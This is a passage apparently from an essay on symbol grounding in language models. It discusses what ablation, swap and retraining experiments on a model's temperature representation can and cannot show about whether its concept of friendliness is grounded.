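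The audit could not establish why training had kept the mechanism. For example, training might have favoured getting nearer to the target in general rather than getting within 0.5 of it. Ablation can't settle the question, because a mechanism may help with a task by accident, and one that training kept for the task may show no effect when ablated if another part compensates. In a second trial, on word vectors, Quigley and Maynard again found a current effect but could not establish why training had produced it. They haven't yet shown that anyone can meet this requirement in practice, and it may be impossible for models whose training records are private.

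If removing the temperature direction harms a model's judgements of friendliness, researchers could investigate where the link came from by training another copy on text that never describes people as warm or cold. If removing the temperature direction from that copy did not harm its judgements of friendliness, metaphors in the original training text probably created the link. This result would not show that training kept the link because it helped the model judge people correctly, since the link might only have helped the model predict words such as "welcome".

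### What is left to a theory of meaning

Interventions can settle much of the dispute. They can show whether a model's representation of temperature is merely active when it reads about kindness or also affects its judgement, whether setting that representation to a colder value makes the model judge a host less friendly, and whether temperature has a larger effect than other concepts do. Retraining can add evidence about how the link arose.

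Removal and swap experiments can't settle whether causal use of sensory structure amounts to grounding, because people can accept every result and still disagree about what it means. Imagine two models that respond identically to every removal and swap. One learned about temperature only from text, and the other also learned from thermometer readings. Harnad would say that at most the second is grounded. If a concept is determined by its role in the model, both models have the same concept of friendliness. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the answer depends on what training selected in each model.

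A negative result is ambiguous too, because Reinboth and Farkaš use "grounding" for the way a concept first acquires its meaning. A child may learn what "fair" means by sharing out cake and, as an adult, judge whether a court hearing is fair without thinking of food. If a model has likewise built its scale for friendliness from temperature and stored the result, removing temperature will not affect how it uses the concept now, even though the concept first got its meaning from temperature.
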